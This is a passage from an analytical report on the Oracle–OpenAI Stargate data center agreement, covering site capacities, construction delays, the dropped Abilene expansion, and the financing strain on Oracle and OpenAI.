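| Possible expansion near Abilene | not given in September | not given in September | 0.6 GW |

The gaps in the last column matter because the agreement's main term is a number of gigawatts. Oracle's fact sheet lists buildings and acres for the Texas and New Mexico sites, but not their power capacity. The description of Shackelford as "gigawatt-scale" comes from a statement Oracle posted in November 2026, which Dina (2026) quotes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

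OpenAI wrote that the three sites named in September and the Abilene expansion "can deliver over 5.5 gigawatts", but Oracle said the 5.5 gigawatts also included the original Abilene campus. Oracle's version must be right, because otherwise the new capacity would exceed the agreement's limit of 4.5 gigawatts. Subtracting the original campus's 1.2 gigawatts and the expansion's 0.6 leaves about 3.7 gigawatts for Shackelford, Doña Ana and Wisconsin, an average of about 1.2 gigawatts each.

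Michigan's 1 gigawatt brought the planned capacity of the four new campuses to about 4.7 gigawatts by the end of October, slightly more than the agreement's 4.5. If all four reached their planned size, OpenAI and Oracle could fulfill the agreement without the expansion at Abilene.

Shackelford was the furthest along. Construction had begun, and Oracle expected the first building in the second half of 2026. Doña Ana had no delivery date, since county commissioners had just approved the bond that allowed it to proceed. Both were to generate electricity on site from natural gas, Shackelford with piston engines and Doña Ana with turbines. Abilene, by contrast, draws mainly on the Texas grid.

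Oracle's fact sheet also puts private investment in Doña Ana at "up to $165 billion" over the project's whole lifetime. That presumably includes replacing the computers, perhaps more than once, so it can't be compared directly with the $225 billion for building 4.5 gigawatts. Spent entirely on new capacity at Foxconn's rate, $165 billion would pay for about 3.5 gigawatts, nearly as much as all three September sites together.

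### Nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion

On 23 September, OpenAI also announced two sites with SoftBank, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. They are not part of the Oracle agreement and could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reported that the five new sites would provide 7 gigawatts, but the total of "nearly 7" gigawatts that OpenAI gave also included Abilene and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave.

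Oracle's 5.5 gigawatts and SoftBank's 1.5 add up to 7 before counting CoreWeave's capacity, so OpenAI must have rounded a figure or left out part of what the sites "can" deliver. The new Oracle capacity, including the Abilene expansion, was about 4.3 gigawatts, or about three fifths of the total. Most of it had not been built yet, so OpenAI called the whole amount "planned capacity".

The "over $400 billion in investment over the next three years" is harder to break down because OpenAI did not say what it counted. Rent can't be most of it, since by September 2028 OpenAI would have paid Oracle for little more than a year of the new contract, or about $80 billion even at the full rate. If the $400 billion is construction spending, it works out at about $57 billion per gigawatt, within Nvidia's range but well above Foxconn's later estimate. Excluding Abilene, whose 1.2 gigawatts cost about $31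 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, raises the figure for the rest to about $64 billion per gigawatt, more than any of the published estimates. OpenAI may have expected unusually high costs or counted some rent as investment.

OpenAI announced on 29 April 2026 that it had signed contracts for all 10 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). That was four months later than it had promised in September, but well ahead of the original target of 2029.

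## Construction, delays and financing, December 2025 to December 2026

The press began reporting trouble at the Oracle sites four months before OpenAI reached its 10-gigawatt goal on paper. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the projects, that Oracle had moved delivery of several data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. The sources blamed shortages of skilled labor and materials and said Oracle would still build the same total amount, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages*.

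Oracle denied the report and said no site needed to meet its contractual commitments was late. Both accounts could be true if Oracle had been aiming to finish some buildings earlier than the contract required. The cost of such a delay also depends on when it happens. The contract's revenue starts in fiscal 2028, and a building that slipped from November 2027 to February 2028 would still open within that fiscal year.

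Earlier that week Magouyrk had told analysts that Oracle had delivered about 400 megawatts across all its customers in one quarter, and that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200s. Tom's Hardware took this to mean nearly 200,000 GPUs. If Magouyrk was counting single GPUs, 96,000 would nearly fill two of Abilene's eight buildings, the same number Oracle described as operational three months later.

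### The dropped expansion at Abilene

On 6 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped their plan to add about 600 megawatts to the original 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene. They had never signed a lease for the expansion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), negotiations had "dragged over financing and OpenAI's changing needs". Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* (2026) adds that OpenAI had been reluctant to provide demand forecasts. The financing and forecasting problems were probably connected, since lenders want to know how much space a tenant will use and for how long.

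The Information reported that the "real reason" was that the expansion site would not have power for about a year. By then Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin, which Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) says has one-tenth the cost per token (a word or part of one) of the GB200 generation. The article concludes that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware. That follows only if the companies had already committed to GB200s for the expansion. Otherwise Oracle could have installed Vera Rubin racks there too, and the late power would be enough to explain why OpenAI preferred other sites.

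Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing expansion, said publicly that the company had considered the expansion and chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. Winter weather had knocked out liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene and taken several buildings offline for days. Much of the coverage discussed that outage, but it is a weak reason to abandon a long lease.

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta about leasing it. Nvidia wanted to keep its rival AMD's chips off the site. Neither Meta nor Crusoe confirmed a lease, and Epoch AI now lists the neighboring campus as Microsoft's.

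Oracle replied on 9 March that the reports about Abilene were "false and incorrect". It said that two buildings were fully operational, that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep", and that it had completed leasing for the 4.5 gigawatts. None of this contradicted Bloomberg's report about the expansion. Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, then clarified that the companies were not going ahead with the expansion lease but that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement "remains on track", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). The next day Oracle posted again that Abilene was on schedule and that any claim of delay there was inaccurate.

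The four other campuses already had enough planned capacity for the 4.5 gigawatts without the Abilene expansion, but readers could easily mistake its loss for a cut to the larger agreement. The expansion was next to the existing campus and had the same developer, so "Abilene" could mean either. In September 2025 the companies had also listed the expansion with the new Oracle sites. Social media accounts then shortened the story to "canceled", and a fake LinkedIn post by a supposed insider seemed to confirm it.

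Oracle made the confusion worse by defending the existing campus and the 4.5 gigawatts, neither of which Bloomberg had disputed, without mentioning the expansion. Shareholders were suing Oracle over its disclosures about the building program, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this is why the company responded so forcefully.

### The sites in 2026

Abilene is the only site known to be running. According to Epoch AI, the two buildings operating in March gave OpenAI about 206 megawatts of computing equipment, a quarter of the planned total. The other six buildings were due by mid-2026. On 20 November Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete", so at least some of the work missed the schedule Oracle had defended in March. Oracle didn't say how much capacity was in use, but it was evidently large, since OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there.

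Oracle's quarterly results suggest that most of Abilene's capacity arrived between June and early September. Oracle (2026) reported that it delivered 850 megawatts across all its customers between June and August, and more than 300,000 GPUs between the end of May and early September. Six buildings at Abilene would total 900 megawatts and 300,000 GPUs. Oracle did not break down the deliveries by site, and some must have gone to other customers, but Abilene may well account for much of the total.

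Shackelford County, the next Texas site, had no announced operating capacity in November but was close to receiving its first chips. Oracle had planned to deliver the first building in the second half of 2026. Oracle said in its November statement that the campus was "fully permitted" and that the handover of Vera Rubin racks was on track for "the coming weeks", which would be at the end of that period or just after it. OpenAI would then need time to put the racks into operation.

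The New Mexico site, known as Project Jupiter, has the most serious problem, which is getting natural gas. In April 2026, under public pressure, Oracle replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which pollute less but also run on natural gas. The campus needs a gas pipeline about 27 kilometers long, but the connection point is on state land, and the state has refused access twice, most recently on 14 July.

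The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in July that the project could be one to two years late. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian summary of its findings, goes through the ways around the problem:

- The pipeline company, Transwestern, applied to the federal energy regulator for a fast approval that takes 60 days if nobody objects. Objections remained when the period ended in May, and a full review takes 18 to 24 months.
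- Transwestern then looked at an exemption for pipelines that operate within one state, but conceded that the project did not qualify.
- It also looked for a route around the state land. Its preferred route was rejected, a landowner blocked another, and nobody had studied a third.
- Trucks could bring liquefied gas, but only enough for 100 to 200 megawatts. Every 100 megawatts would take about 55 tankers a day, so the full 2.45 gigawatts would take about 1,350.

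By mid-July the state had not issued an air permit for the fuel cells either, or set a date for the hearing. In September Oracle cited force majeure (events outside a party's control that excuse it from meeting a contract on time) and asked to postpone lease and loan payments, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026). Oracle risks owing rent on a campus that has no electricity and earns nothing from OpenAI.

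Oracle's credit rating is the obstacle in Wisconsin, where Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Vantage are building a campus of nearly 1 gigawatt at Port Washington for roughly $15 billion. That figure probably excludes the chips, since a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about that much without computers. The state regulator requires large customers to guarantee that they will pay for the power plants a utility builds for them. According to *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026), Oracle said in a sworn affidavit that this would require a letter of credit "exceeding $7 billion", which could cost more than $100 million a year.

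A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not, so Oracle would not have to hand over the $7 billion unless it defaulted. But banks count such promises against the amount they are willing to lend. Oracle asked the regulator to reopen the rule, but the regulator declined to act, saying the rule protected existing customers. Companies rated A- or better are exempt, but Oracle's rating is now three notches below that.

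Fewer reports have covered the Michigan campus. OpenAI described it in 2026 as a 1-gigawatt project under construction, and Ludlow cited it in March as a sign that the larger agreement was on track. Neither gave an operating capacity.

Oracle mentioned only Abilene and Shackelford in its November statement, although the agreement depends heavily on Project Jupiter in New Mexico. If "gigawatt-scale" means about 1 gigawatt, the Shackelford, Wisconsin and Michigan sites together provide about 3 of the 4.5 gigawatts, and Oracle would need at least 1.5 gigawatts from Project Jupiter or a site it has not yet announced.

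### How Oracle pays before OpenAI does

While Oracle waits for the contract's large payments to begin, it has spent far more cash than its business brings in, so its free cash flow has been negative.

| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $20.8 billion | $21.2 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion | −$23.7 billion |
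| June to August 2026 | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |

Customers' advance payments supplied $11.4 billion of the cash from operations in the quarter shown in the last row, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Without them, free cash flow that quarter would have been about −$16.8 billion.

Oracle (2026) reported in June that it had covered its fiscal 2026 shortfall by raising $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in stock. It had planned to spend $50 billion that year but exceeded that by more than 10 percent. The Standard's *Oracles AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt* reported that Oracle forecast capital expenditure of up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, of which customers would repay up to $25 billion. Oracle also planned to raise another $40 billion, half of it by selling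 shares gradually on the market.

Some customers now pay for their chips in advance or supply their own, which reduces the amount of money Oracle must raise. Oracle put the total value of this hardware at $75 billion. But it linked these arrangements mainly to contracts it signed between December 2025 and May 2026, well after the OpenAI agreement, so Oracle is probably still paying for most of OpenAI's chips itself.

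In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one notch above speculative grade, or "junk". Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so another cut would reduce the number of possible lenders. By 19 October a quoted price for insuring Oracle's debt against default over five years had reached 2.95 percent a year, or $295,000 a year to insure $10 million.

Oracle tried to reassure investors at its investor day on 28 October. *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said Oracle needed up to $20 billion more, the "final amount" for the current round of investment. Oracle would raise no further money from stock or bond investors through fiscal 2030, except to refinance old debt. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and to reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. The shares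 rose almost 11 percent that day.

The $20 billion was the unraised half of the $40 billion that Oracle had announced in June, but the promise to raise no more than that was new. Maxson also expected Oracle to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years and to have more than 10 in total by the end of May 2028, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). These figures cover all of Oracle's customers. To add all 7 gigawatts by that date, Oracle would have to deliver about 1 gigawatt per quarter, compared with 850 megawatts in the summer of 2026.

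Oracle raised the money within days, on expensive terms. On 2 November it sold $10 billion of stock at $116 a share, about 20 percent below the closing price on investor day. It also sold $10 billion of bonds with interest rates from 7 to 8.65 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Interest on the bonds will cost it $700 million to $865 million a year. In June Oracle had said it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026, so investors have some reason to treat the word "final" with caution.

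### What "fully funded" leaves out

On 20 November, a minute after the stock market closed, Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It said that its vendor financing (credit or delayed payment terms from suppliers) was in place, and that any further talks with vendors were only "additional options". It also said that media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina notes that Oracle did not say which reports it meant.

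The claim is plausible for fiscal 2027. Oracle had $36.4 billion in cash at the end of August and raised about $20 billion in November. It still planned to spend $62 billion to $67 billion on capital expenditure by May 2027. Even without advance payments from customers, its operations would bring in about $35 billion at the summer's rate. Oracle would then end the fiscal year with $25 billion to $30 billion, before dividends and debt repayments.

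The outlook for fiscal 2028 is less certain. Oracle expects capital expenditure to remain at its peak that year, and its forecast depends on customers starting to pay for the new sites. If the New Mexico site opens a year or two late, some of that revenue will also be delayed.

The fundraising limit also leaves out much of what Oracle will owe. At the end of August, Oracle had $125 billion in borrowings and another $288 billion in commitments for leases that had not started, nearly all for data centers. Accounting rules keep those leases off the balance sheet until they begin. Vendor financing does not count toward the $20 billion limit either, and Oracle has not said how much it has arranged. Ehsan points out that this financing shifts obligations onto partners and leaves Oracle more dependent on a few large AI customers.

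OpenAI is the most important of those customers. If Oracle's contracted revenue of $664 billion includes the whole $300 billion contract, OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of it. Oracle can finance all the buildings and chips and still lose heavily if OpenAI cannot pay for the capacity.

OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly, but its losses still exceed its revenue. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. By the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

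The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, more than all of OpenAI's current revenue. A first-year bill of $30 billion in fiscal 2028 would take about 60 percent of revenue at the November rate, and OpenAI can increase its revenue before that year begins in June 2027. But OpenAI is already losing money, even before the large payments start, so it will need either much more revenue or continued support from investors.

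### The 10-gigawatt lease in Ohio

OpenAI made a much larger commitment in August 2026, when it leased a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus matches the capacity target for all of Stargate, which OpenAI had already reached in contracted capacity in April. If the April total included none of the campus, OpenAI's contracted capacity has doubled to about 20 gigawatts, and Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts have fallen from 45 percent of the total to less than a quarter.

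OpenAI's plans now exceed the $500 billion pledge. At the pledge's rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the Ohio campus would cost another $500 billion to build and equip, bringing the total to about $1 trillion. As with the Oracle agreement, someone other than OpenAI must first raise the money for construction. SoftBank, which was still looking for sites in July 2025, is now OpenAI's landlord for more than twice the 4.5 gigawatts that Oracle agreed to provide.
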